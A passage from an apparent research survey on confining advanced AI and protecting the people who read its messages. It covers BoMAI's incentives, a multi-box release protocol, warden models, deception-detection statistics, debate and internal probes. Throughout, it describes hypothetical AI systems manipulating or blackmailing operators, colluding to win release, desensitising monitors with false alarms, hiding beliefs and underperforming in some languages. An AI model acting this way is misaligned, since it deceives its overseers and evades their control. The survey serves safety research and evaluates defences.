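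- **Plausible answers.** Christiano pointed out that the operator gets answers that look good, which may not be good. Cohen replied that a cancer researcher could test a proposal outside, return wiser, and ask again. The AI could also argue against its own proposals in a later episode, but a critic noted that those arguments would be chosen to sound good too.
- **Keeping the operator in.** Someone who describes their symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment will leave if the answer is yes. If 15 steps remain, that honest answer could cost BoMAI 15 points, so it would say no. A single reward for the whole episode, which the operator could enter at any time, would reduce this incentive.
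- **Ideas that spread.** BoMAI might win high rewards by teaching the operator a world view that called for generosity towards it. The operator might then spread those ideas outside. One commenter feared that very persuasive bad ideas could do lasting damage to humanity, even though the AI had not designed them to spread.

Cohen thought a disaster of this last kind unlikely, because nothing in BoMAI's reward would steer it towards one. If BoMAI manipulated an operator, its makers could change the arrangement and try again, perhaps with a second person watching for manipulation. A critic replied that repeated attempts increase the danger. For example, if each redesign stopped one form of manipulation but led to another, and 2% of forms were catastrophic, twenty attempts would carry about a 33% chance of catastrophe.

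Another commenter argued that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator, because manipulation would be the easier way to earn the reward. On this view, a gullible operator keeps everyone safe, and choosing someone very hard to manipulate would give the AI more reason to look for a flaw in the room. Cohen disagreed, saying that the safety came from the AI having no goals outside the room, which was true only if the room was secure. The two positions are compatible, because an operator who resists manipulation only makes the AI more useful if the room is secure, but gives it a reason to find a flaw if there is one.

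Cohen and colleagues considered whether BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause harm outside unless it received a high reward. It would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. They answered that BoMAI could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This defence depends on the operator still thinking clearly, so it fails if BoMAI has already persuaded the operator to act for it.

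The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for a stranger objection. BoMAI looks for a simple program that predicts what it will see, and one candidate might simulate a universe whose inhabitants had worked out what BoMAI observes. They could supply accurate predictions for years, then a false one that made BoMAI write something dangerous. Each false prediction would count against their program, so they could do this only a limited number of times. But the theorem permits any finite number of bad episodes, and one might be enough. Cohen later replaced the rule for weighing models, though the published guarantee still provides nothing definite about early episodes.

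### Confined systems that check each other

Captors could avoid persuasion by receiving no messages. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes confining several very different superintelligences separately and letting them judge one another. They cannot write to people or talk directly to each other. Each may submit a proof in ordinary language that it is aligned, which roughly means that it has the aims people want it to have. It may also ask permission to modify itself, or report a hidden message in another system's submission. The other systems vote on each submission without seeing one another's votes.

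Systems gain or lose reputation according to whether their votes are right. The protocol judges this without a human, by looking for the largest group of systems that usually agree with each other, which Negozio calls the consistent group, and accepting its majority verdict. A system gets out if it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems accept its proof. After the first release, a system that is already free must also check each candidate.

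The reasoning resembles a story about students who claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. Their professor separates them and asks each one which tyre was flat. Honest students will give the same answer, while liars who have not planned one probably won't.

Negozio turns this into a theorem. Suppose two honest systems each make mistakes independently on 10% of submissions. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time. With ten systems, at least two of them honest, and 200 submissions, the theorem gives at least a 98.9% chance of identifying exactly the honest ones.

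The protocol depends almost entirely on its assumption about dishonest pairs, which is doubtful. Two systems that approve everything will agree 100% of the time without communicating. If six of the ten did this, they would form the largest consistent group, and the protocol would treat their approval of each other's proofs as correct. Approving everything is an obvious choice for systems that all want to get out, which weakens Negozio's argument that liars, with endless false standards to choose from, would have no way to settle on the same one. The professor's question works because it asks for a detail. If the professor had asked only whether there was a flat tyre, every liar would have said yes.

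The rule against hidden messages has a similar gap. A system that reports one earns a very large reward, and the protocol terminates the sender if the consistent group confirms the report. Negozio adds that if nobody detects a message, nobody receives it. However, the intended recipient could understand a message and choose not to report it, particularly if the sender offered more than the reward.

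Negozio acknowledges that the proposal does not explain how to build the boxes or make the systems different enough, and that more boxes mean more chances of escape. If each of ten systems had an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be almost 10%. The captors also get no work from the confined systems. Their only benefit is a released superintelligence whose proof no human has checked.

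### Does the trained system want the reward?

Each of these designs rewards a certain kind of behaviour, which helps only if the system wants the reward. In machine learning, a reward is a number that a training program uses to adjust a model. Training favours models that score well, but models with very different aims can earn the same scores.

Suppose one counterfactual oracle wants its unread forecasts to be accurate, while another wants to be released and forecasts accurately because training would otherwise change it. They give the same answers in every scored episode, so the captors cannot tell them apart by their scores. With a 1% erasure rate, a manipulative message from the second oracle has a 99% chance of reaching a reader. If that oracle could tell beforehand which answers people would read, it could manipulate readers without losing any points. Captors can prevent this by storing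 each answer before randomly deciding whether to erase it, but they would still be relying on the oracle to care about its score in the 1% of cases where the answer is erased.

BoMAI avoids the problem in theory because, by definition, it chooses the actions it predicts will earn the most reward in the current episode. But nobody can run that algorithm, and a practical version would probably be a trained neural network, whose aims the proof does not cover. Training on each episode's score does not reward a network for sacrificing the present episode for a later one, but it also does little to remove a long-term aim that does not lower its scores during training. A network with such an aim could satisfy its operators for a thousand episodes, then give an operator an idea to act on after leaving the room.

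The multi-box protocol uses the systems' wish for release as their incentive to be honest. Safe and dangerous systems have the same reason to behave well, just as they have the same reason to claim to be safe in the signalling model. A dangerous system could vote accurately 199 times to build its reputation and then approve a false proof, which would lower its rate of agreement with honest systems by at most half a percentage point. If most of the consistent group approved the same false proof, the protocol would accept it.

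## What can protect the person who reads the messages?

Captors who cannot be sure that a system has no reason to persuade them can still organize the people who read its messages so that persuading one of them achieves little. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues noted that the role-play games had shown some of the strategies an AI might use, but that nobody had explored countermeasures. Researchers have since tested warnings and training on several thousand volunteers. The proposals for committees, separated powers and waiting periods are still supported only by argument.

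### Rules written before the first message

Captors can settle the rules before reading any messages, while the system has no influence over them. A 2022 LessWrong post, *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, applies this idea to testing. Captors begin with automated tests that return only a percentage. If the system passes, they move to longer outputs and to tools for looking inside the model. If it fails at any stage, they retrain or shelve it. They skip any test that would reveal too little to justify giving the system another chance to manipulate them.

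Rules work best when they depend on something easy to see. To follow the rule "end the session if the system seems manipulative", a reader must judge whether the system is being manipulative, and the system may already be influencing that judgement. The rule "end the session if the system asks for anything outside its assigned job" requires much less judgement, and a colleague can check the log to see whether the reader followed it.

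Readers may also come to think that a rule should change, perhaps for reasons the system has given them. Captors could delay any change and require the consent of people who have not read the messages. Hal Finney, who commented on Yudkowsky's rules for the role-play game, suggested that other people question the gatekeeper publicly before play and offer reasons for keeping the AI in. He wanted to make any later change of mind more convincing to outsiders, but colleagues could also use a record of such questioning to hold a real captor to their original reasons. Some gatekeepers lost the game after firmly resolving to say no, so a rule that only the reader can enforce is weak protection.

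### Separating the reader from the release

In the standard game, one person both talks to the AI and has the power to release it, but real captors can give these roles to different people. Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of the research organisation RAND recommend this in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They hypothesise that even a superintelligence could not be sure of persuading people, and would risk detection by trying. They suggest requiring several people to authorise important actions, and dividing secrets among them.

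In the simplest form of secret sharing, the release key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each of two captors receives one point on the line. Together they can draw the line and find the key, but neither can narrow it down alone, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. With curves instead of lines, captors can require any three people out of five, or any other number out of a group, to combine their points.

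*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) adds "out-of-band" approval, given by a separate route such as a hardware device that the AI's messages cannot reach. The paper accepts that an AI can gain control through manipulation, but argues that one conversation should never be enough to authorise a critical action.

A key protects only the official way out. Babcock and colleagues warned that an action that releases an AI may look harmless, such as plugging something in, especially to people who don't understand its significance. Yudkowsky mentioned that a real AI might persuade a night janitor with a phone if security were lax. The rules of the game exclude the janitor, but captors have to consider everyone who can reach the equipment.

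A reader who cannot release a system can still become its advocate. The 2022 post gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's LaMDA chatbot and came to see it as "a sweet kid". Lemoine shared confidential information about it, invited a lawyer to represent it, complained about Google to a member of a congressional committee, and lost his job. According to the post, this was an accident, since LaMDA was probably not pursuing any goal. A system with a goal could try to produce the same result deliberately.

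### Committees and how they fail

Yudkowsky suggested several committee games for other people to try. In one, the AI must convince all the gatekeepers or a majority of them. In another, any gatekeeper can physically release the AI, but is allowed to only if all of them agree. The AI may talk secretly with any member, who can tell the others the truth about the conversation or lie.

Suppose the AI has an independent 10% chance of persuading each of five members. Its chance of release depends heavily on what they need to do:

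| What release requires | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| All five members | 0.001% |
| Any three members | 0.9% |
| Any one member | 41% |

A committee in which each member can open the box alone is therefore about four times as risky as a single gatekeeper, even if its rules require members to agree first. Similarly, according to the 2022 post, each additional person who sees the output is an additional point of failure, even if that person is well-informed and well-meaning. Captors should require many people to act together to release the AI, but show its messages to only a few.

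The low figures also assume that members fail independently. If the AI had a 2% chance of finding an argument that convinced everyone, requiring a unanimous vote would still leave at least a 2% chance of release, 2,000 times the figure in the table. Colleagues with the same training and worries are more likely to be convinced by the same argument. Secret conversations increase the risk, because the AI can start with the most sympathetic member, who then argues its case to the others as a trusted colleague. Captors could give every member the full log and have them vote before discussing it. Alternatively, some members could avoid the messages and see only independently gathered evidence, though they would still depend on the readers to explain what the AI had proposed.

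The 2022 post proposes a "Box Contest" to measure such arrangements. A player acting as the researcher earns points for correctly answering a list of scientific questions, but must open channels to the AI to get the answers. A team of persuasion experts plays the AI, and the researcher receives a large penalty if it escapes. The average score over many games would show how well an arrangement combines safety with usefulness.

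One commenter thought this would be wasted effort, since people who have a capable, hostile AI in a box are probably doomed anyway. Another replied that they still used a password, even though the best criminals could probably get into their bank account. The reply is reasonable for systems of roughly human ability, because an imperfect safeguard could make a real difference against them.

### Time limits and cooling-off periods

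The 2022 post also recommends delays before important decisions, because people judge better when they have time to think. The role-play games cannot test this, since the players skip any waiting period.

In the experiments on policy opinions, AI's effect shrank by about 85% over five to ten months, which gives a rough idea of how long a delay would need to be. If the effect faded at a steady rate, it halved every two to four months, and a week's wait would have removed less than a tenth of it. Fading may be faster in the first few days, which would make short delays more useful. But a delay probably helps mainly because other people can check the system's claims before anyone acts. The reader should receive no new messages during the delay, or the system could keep trying to persuade them every day.

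There is even less evidence about limits on the length of a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found no relation between length and persuasion in an experiment with a manipulative chatbot, but everyone sent between seven and ten messages. The result therefore doesn't show whether a four-hour session is more dangerous for a captor than a half-hour one.

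### Choosing and preparing the readers

Most research on human error in security concerns ordinary staff spread across large companies. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that very few people need to deal directly with a confined AI, so captors can screen and train them much more carefully. But they could face extremely clever trickery, and the high stakes could cause stress and mistakes. A staff member might also release the AI deliberately for ideological reasons. Confidence was a poor guide to who would win the role-play games, so screening should not rely on how confident candidates feel.

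Babcock and colleagues also recommend supervision by people outside the conversation, tested with varied drills. For example, a supervisor could slip an improper request into the system's messages and see whether the reader reports it. Developers may ignore or disable an alarm that often goes off for no reason. Captors may also have to censor an alarm's details, presumably because investigators would otherwise read what the AI had written. According to Babcock's slides, publishing an AI's output is much riskier than showing it to developers.

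There is now some evidence on whether preparing readers helps, though none of it comes from professional guards. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand showed some participants a one-paragraph warning before an AI argued with them about politics. It explained that someone can instruct a language model to persuade and that the model may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved the AI's persuasive effect. Telling people which side the AI would take made no significant further difference, and the warning did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

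*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson in which people played the part of a language model going through training. Afterwards, an AI asked them to donate to a charity, asked them for money without giving a cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel. The lesson reduced the odds that the AI succeeded by 42% overall, but this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%). Success rates fell for the charity appeal as well as for the suspicious request for money without a cause, so the lesson may have made people more resistant in general without making them much better at telling good appeals from bad ones.

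### Warnings during the conversation

Captors can also warn readers while they are reading. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool in which an animated dog alerts people to tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. They compared these alerts with a briefing beforehand, and tested versions of both that required a written response. Smith and colleagues labelled a chatbot's manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained the hidden aim they might serve. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a permanent banner above a chatbot that took the user's side in personal conflicts.

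| Source | People | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 | One-paragraph warning beforehand | Political persuasion 48% weaker |
| Fan and colleagues | 274 | Training game beforehand | Odds of persuasion 42% lower |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 150, in five groups | Briefing beforehand | No significant effect |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Same experiment | Alerts during the chat | People followed 53.7% of steered recommendations instead of 71.7% |
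| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Same experiment | Alerts that required a written response | 63.0%, not significantly different from no alerts |
| Smith and colleagues | 488 | Labels and explanations during the chat | Beliefs shifted 3.3 points instead of 15.3 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610 | Permanent banner about flattery | Less trust in the AI, but no reliable change in its influence |

The two results on advance warnings do not necessarily conflict. With about 30 people in each group, Poonsiriwong and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect. The banner is a more serious counterexample because the experiment was large. People who saw it rated the chatbot as less objective, but they felt just as well understood, were just as convinced that they were in the right, and were no more willing to repair the conflict. A warning about false claims may therefore do little against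 a system that makes its reader feel good, and Ibrahim and colleagues caution that such labels may give "a false sense of protection".

Noticing manipulation and resisting it also seem to be partly separate. In the Watchdog experiment, 80% of people never flagged a manipulative reply, yet the simple alerts still changed what they chose. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, even with labels, people rarely challenged the chatbot's motives and disputed its statements roughly six times as often.

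The labels in that experiment came from information that captors would not have. The researchers instructed the chatbot to plan each tactic before writing, and took the labels from its plan. They also tried using a model to identify tactics from the text alone. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, their agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with them was no more than 0.11.

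### The warden study

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a warden model, a second AI that reads a person's conversation with the first AI and privately warns the person of suspected manipulation. The warden sees only the text of the conversation, not the first AI's private reasoning, and it cannot block or change a message. After each message from the first AI, it either stays silent or sends the person a note of two or three sentences with one concrete suggestion.

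The 120 participants each made four decisions, each after a conversation of about nine to eleven messages with an AI. The AI was an adversary with a hidden goal in two of the four conversations, chosen at random, and an honest assistant in the others. Some participants had a warden throughout, and the rest had none. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

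Adversaries achieved their goal in 65.4% of cases without a warden and 30.4% with one. The 65.4% may include people who would have made the adversary's preferred choice anyway, but that does not affect the comparison between the two groups.

| Decision | Adversary's hidden goal | Fall in success with a warden (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Which fund to invest in | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 |
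| Which files a coding assistant may use | Access to the whole home directory | 39 |
| Which plan to present to a board | The riskier plan | 38 |
| Which candidate to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 (not statistically significant) |

The warden also made people warier of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. The harm to honest assistants was less clear in the file task, where people usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading one file, instead of refusing outright.

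Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common adversaries are. If a successful manipulation and a lost piece of good advice are equally bad, a warden is worthwhile at these rates when more than about 20% of systems are adversaries. If manipulation is nine times as bad, as an unsafe release was in the earlier example, the threshold falls below 3%. Captors who seriously doubt their system should therefore accept many false alarms.

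Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated interactions in which a language model took the person's place, across 14 scenarios, including one in which a confined AI asks its operator for unrestricted internet access. Wardens reduced adversaries' success from 34.7% to 12.3%, but also reduced honest assistants' success by 14.8 points. A warden no more capable than the model it was protecting still reduced adversaries' success to 13.5%, compared with 10.8% for one as capable as the adversary. This is encouraging for captors who have no trusted system as capable as the one they have confined. But the simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how much one would help a person.

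The warden succeeded where the text-only labels had failed, perhaps because it did not have to name the right tactic. Its useful notes were often about the decision itself. In one, it told an investor to trust their own calculation of the expected return, and in another it pointed out that a website project did not need access to every personal file. If that explanation is right, a warden will help least when there is no clear answer. Its weakest result was in hiring, the task that depends most on judgement. Deciding whether an AI is safe to release is more like hiring than like choosing the fund with the highest return.

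It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the notes. Knowing that a warden was watching for manipulation was itself a warning, and Orchinik and Rand's single paragraph had a similar proportional effect on political persuasion. Only simulations have compared a warden that could explain the risk with one that could send only a fixed notice of it, and adversaries succeeded 23 points less often against the first.

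### A system that knows about the warden

The volunteers had little to lose and talked only briefly. Over months of daily work, false alarms could lead a captor to ignore the warden. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research in which people responded less and less to repeated warnings, although varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. A confined system could speed this up by writing harmless messages that set off the warden, then attempt something serious once the captor had stopped reading the notes.

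The adversaries in the study had no training against the warden, and their basic instructions didn't mention one. A system that expected a warden could avoid the signs that wardens look for, such as false urgency, guilt or mounting pressure, and mislead with selected true statements. The study's warden had instructions to stay silent when its concerns were speculative, so it might let such messages pass without a note. Training a system against a particular warden would test this directly. The result for weak wardens cannot settle the question, because the capability gap between two commercial models is small compared with the one captors of a superintelligence would face.

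A warden also gives the captor a second model to trust. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, although it was sometimes wrong. If the warden is unsafe or doesn't understand what it reads, the captor may be reassured when it gives no warning. Its notes are also a new private channel to the person the captors are trying to protect. The captors could narrow that channel by allowing only a fixed warning, but the simulations suggest that this would lose much of the benefit.

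Smith and colleagues also warn of what they call a "protective honeypot": people who know they will get a warning may keep talking to a manipulative system that they ought to leave. Captors could guard against this by setting a rule beforehand, such as ending the session after a second serious warning and letting someone who has not read the conversation decide whether to resume. Captors could also test the warden by inserting manipulative messages of their own and counting how many it misses.

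## How can a captor judge whether a message is honest?

A warden's note or a colleague's objection can make a reader suspicious, but someone still has to decide whether to believe the system's message. People are poor at judging honesty from a message alone. They do better when they can check the claim or compare it with information the system did not choose to show them.

### How well people spot lies

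*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. Usually half the statements were true, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Accuracy varied little from study to study.

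Text removes distractions such as a nervous manner, which might help a captor judge honesty. Bond and DePaulo found that people told lies from truths more accurately with written transcripts than with silent video, but not significantly more or less accurately than with sound recordings. Some of the impressions people rely on would also favour a language model, because a capable one can write fluent, consistent text whether or not it is true. According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (correlation 0.59). Experiments in *The Source of the Truth Bias* suggest that people believe statements that seem internally consistent.

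Most of these experiments involved brief encounters between strangers, whereas captors may correspond for months with a system that has reason to mislead them. The board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances and often betray them, is a closer match. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) studied twelve online games between players from the Diplomacy community. Senders marked each message as true or a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed it. Only about 5% of the 17,289 messages were lies.

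A recipient who believed everything would have been right about 95% of the time without catching any lies. Peskov and colleagues therefore used a score from 0 to 1 that is high only for people who catch most lies and make few false accusations. Recipients scored a little over 0.2. A score that low means they missed at least three-quarters of the lies, or were wrong in at least three-quarters of their accusations. A computer model that used the conversation and the balance of power in the game did nearly as well. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which studies deceptive offers in the same game, notes that skilled players learn to recognise offers that sound too good to be true, while typical players struggle to.

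Accuracy also depends on how many of the messages are honest. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Serota, Park and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments in which accuracy rose steadily with the share of honest messages. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, a reader would be right about 60% of the time if 95% of the messages were honest, but only about half the time if 20% were. Captors therefore need a measure of evidence that does not change with the share of honest messages.

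### What one favourable verdict is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. Captors multiply their odds that the system is safe by this ratio. The captor in the release example started with odds of 1:4 and needed 9:1, so all the evidence together must have a likelihood ratio of 36.

Suppose the system writes that it is safe, and the captor has a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest messages. The message passes 90% of the time if the system is safe and 20% of the time if it is not, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 in favor of safety.

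| Independent passes | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 2 | 20.25 | 84% |
| 3 | 91 | 96% |

The captor needs three passes to raise the probability of safety from 20% to at least 90%. A flag counts against the system more heavily than a pass counts for it, because a flag's likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.8, or 1/8. One flag would lower the probability of safety from 20% to 3%, and the system would then need four passes to reach 90%.

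If a person is right 54% of the time about both lies and truths, a favourable judgement from them has a likelihood ratio of 0.54 / 0.46, or about 1.17. One such judgement raises the probability that the system is safe from 20% to about 23%, and it would take 23 independent ones to reach 90%. Real judges would disagree, and each unfavourable judgement cancels a favourable one. If the system is safe, 100 judges will on average split 54 to 46, a lead of only eight. Reaching a lead of 23 would take nearly 290 judges on average.

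These figures rest on the assumption that an unsafe system knows it is unsafe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model could have harmful aims without being aware enough of them to report them. If that model sincerely said it was safe, even a perfect lie detector would not flag the statement.

### Why three passes may count as one

Captors can multiply the likelihood ratios from several checks only if a mistake in one check does not make a mistake in the next more likely. Checks on a single author seldom meet this condition. Every message comes from a system with the same aims and way of writing, so whatever let the first lie through will probably let the next through too. Using several readers or detectors helps less than it might seem, because three people reading the same message lack the same facts, and three detectors trained on the same examples may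 have the same gaps.

Suppose 10% of unsafe systems write in a way that the detector never flags. Those systems will pass every time, so even a thousand passes cannot give a likelihood ratio above 10 in favor of safety. A captor who started out 20% confident that the system was safe could never get above about 71% by running the detector.

To reach 90%, the captor would need to know that at most one unsafe system in 36 is of this kind. A test could show this with 95% confidence if it included 107 unsafe systems and the detector caught them all. Those systems would also have to resemble the one in the box. Cooney and colleagues, who made a particular effort to build models that lie, produced 13.

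### When the system knows about the detector

A system that knows about a detector can take it into account when deciding whether to lie. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector to a signalling game. The detector is more likely to sound an alarm when a message is false than when it is true, and both players know the two probabilities. If the alarms were random, the messages would be cheap talk, which the receiver has no way to verify. A perfect detector would expose every lie.

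Suppose a hostile system knows which of two pumps is faulty, and the captor can replace only one. Each pump is equally likely to be the faulty one. The captor wants to replace it, and the system wants the captor to replace the other. The system cannot do best by always telling the truth, because the captor would believe it and it would then gain by lying. Always lying would fail too, because the captor would replace the pump it did not name. It therefore mixes truth and lies in proportions that depend on the detector. The formulas that Pawlick and colleagues derived give these results:

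| Lies flagged | Honest messages flagged | How often the system tells the truth | How often the captor picks the right pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 18% | 82% |
| 90% | 20% | 82% | 82% |
| 85% | 15% | Anywhere from 15% to 85% | 85% |

Making the detector more sensitive turns a system that usually lies into one that usually tells the truth. But the captor is right equally often in both cases, so more honest messages don't necessarily leave the captor better off. The captor does best with a detector that makes both kinds of error, missed lies and false alarms, equally often. With that detector, the captor should believe the message unless the alarm sounds.

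In each row, a captor who follows the calculated policy is right as often as the table shows, whatever mixture of truth and lies the system chooses. This holds only if the detector's error rates are known and stay the same. Without a detector, the captor would be right half the time.

A better detector can also benefit the deceiver. In a network where the defender has made 10% of the machines decoys, an attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything. With a good detector, the attacker heeds the alarms and attacks less often, which spares some of the defender's real machines. The attacker is no worse off, because the attacks it gives up were not worth making. Pawlick and Zhu found a similar effect in the first version of their model.

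Release differs from the pump example because a safe system benefits when the captor reaches the right conclusion. Safe and unsafe systems will both claim to be safe, so only the detector's verdict is evidence. In the earlier calculation, even a pass raises the probability only to 53%, so the captor refuses release after a single verdict either way. The detector affects the decision only when the captor can combine its verdict with other independent evidence.

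### Checking the claim instead of the author

Captors don't need to judge whether the AI is honest if they can verify its claim directly. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and an engineer can open a pump to see whether a bearing is worn, and the result doesn't depend on who made the claim. But most advice includes some steps that captors can check and others that require judgement.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal methods for checking an AI's claims, including one from 2026 for a single AI that argues its case. These methods treat the task as a long computation that occasionally needs a person's judgement, and they guarantee a correct result even if the AI is dishonest. However, they count the person's judgements as correct by definition. Suppose captors check a bridge design this way. The computer can verify every calculation, but a person has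 to estimate how much traffic the bridge will carry. If the AI has persuaded that person to accept too low a figure, the method will approve a weak bridge.

Verifying a claim also reveals little about whether the system that made it is safe to release. Safe and unsafe systems both have reason to make true statements that their captors can check, so they are about equally likely to make a claim that is later confirmed. A captor can act on a confirmed claim without giving the next one more trust, but should still ask what the system left out.

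### Known answers and separate copies

Captors can test the AI more directly by asking it questions whose answers they already know. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used this approach on Chinese models trained to suppress certain facts. Three highly capable models scored below 30% for honesty.

A confined system that lies rarely would be harder to catch. Suppose an unsafe system lies in a random 5% of its answers, the same share as the Diplomacy players, and a safe one never gives a wrong answer. Captors would need to ask 45 known-answer questions to have a 90% chance of catching a lie. They would need 70 correct answers in a row to reach a likelihood ratio of 36 in favour of the system being safe. But if the system lies only when it thinks nobody can check, its correct answers are no evidence that it is safe. The known-answer questions must therefore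 look like the real ones, which is difficult with models that are good at recognising tests.

An indirect question may reveal a belief that a model denies when asked directly. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was female (or, in other versions, male) and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, one model said it had no information about this. But when asked to translate an account of a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms for the speaker. On new tasks of this kind, the secret belief showed in the answers or reasoning in 78% of cases for models built on Qwen 3.6 and 60% for those built on the older Qwen 3.5. The researchers had the advantage of knowing what secret to look for.

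Captors can also put the same question to separate copies of a system while varying a detail that should not affect the answer. Two of the other models that Cooney and colleagues trained show why this could work. One gave uncritical praise when the user seemed to be a researcher at Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else. The other did badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in other languages. A captor who compared copies would notice either pattern if they thought to vary who seemed to be asking or the language.

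Disagreement between copies of the AI is more informative than agreement. Suppose captors ask two copies for a detail with ten plausible answers, and honest copies agree 95% of the time. If lying copies picked an answer at random, they would agree 10% of the time, so agreement would be 9.5 times as likely from honest copies as from lying ones. If lying copies both made the same obvious choice 90% of the time, agreement would be only 1.06 times as likely from honest copies. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so the lower figure may often be more accurate.

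Letting copies of the same model confer can make their judgments less accurate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 choose between a true and a false statement. When the copies had to reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven, discussion improved accuracy from 58% to 64% when the judges were a mix of models, but did not improve it when they were all copies of one model.

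Another approach is to show a model its own answer, say that a different model wrote it, and ask whether the answer is correct. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* compares this with asking the model to confess. Hiding who wrote the answer removes one reason for the model to defend it, but the model may still try to make the reader believe it.

### Debate between models

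In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that each will expose the other's errors, including ones the judge would have missed. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that people are in the same position as a consultancy judge whenever they review one model's answer. In earlier experiments, judges did worse with a consultant than with debaters, and many of their mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

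Carro and colleagues tested both arrangements in a study with 507 human judges. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and roughly half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each wrote three contributions of up to 100 words.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy with a consultant barely changed, going from 51% to 49%. The contrast is less striking because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other. With groups that size, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

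Combining judges' answers helped more. When the researchers pooled people's separate answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Captors would benefit from collecting opinions separately and taking a vote, as with the committees discussed earlier.

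Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. AI readers can also miss obvious evidence. In *Among Them* (2025), models from 2024 played 640 games in which one player was secretly an impostor. Impostors gave themselves away in 31 games, and the other players remarked on it in only eight of them. A captor who wants to replace human judges with a small trusted model should first test it on cases with known answers.

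Winning a debate shows only that a claim survived criticism from one opponent. If the confined system supplied both debaters, they might share an interest in a conclusion that favoured its release. The opponent should therefore be a different system, and it must be able to find flaws in the claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system. In all four games, success became less likely as the overseen system grew stronger.

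### Detectors that read internal states

Captors with access to a model's internal activity may not have to rely on its words. The usual tool is a probe trained to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. Training one requires examples of real lies, which are hard to get. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and answered wrongly a question it otherwise gets right. It is harder to tell whether a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying, because it may have come to believe this or may be repeating it by reflex.

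Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that earlier models trained for testing lie detectors believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained their 13 models to state a hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. They compared detectors on these trained lies and on prompted lies, which a model tells because of an instruction or situation in the prompt. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing would score 0.5.

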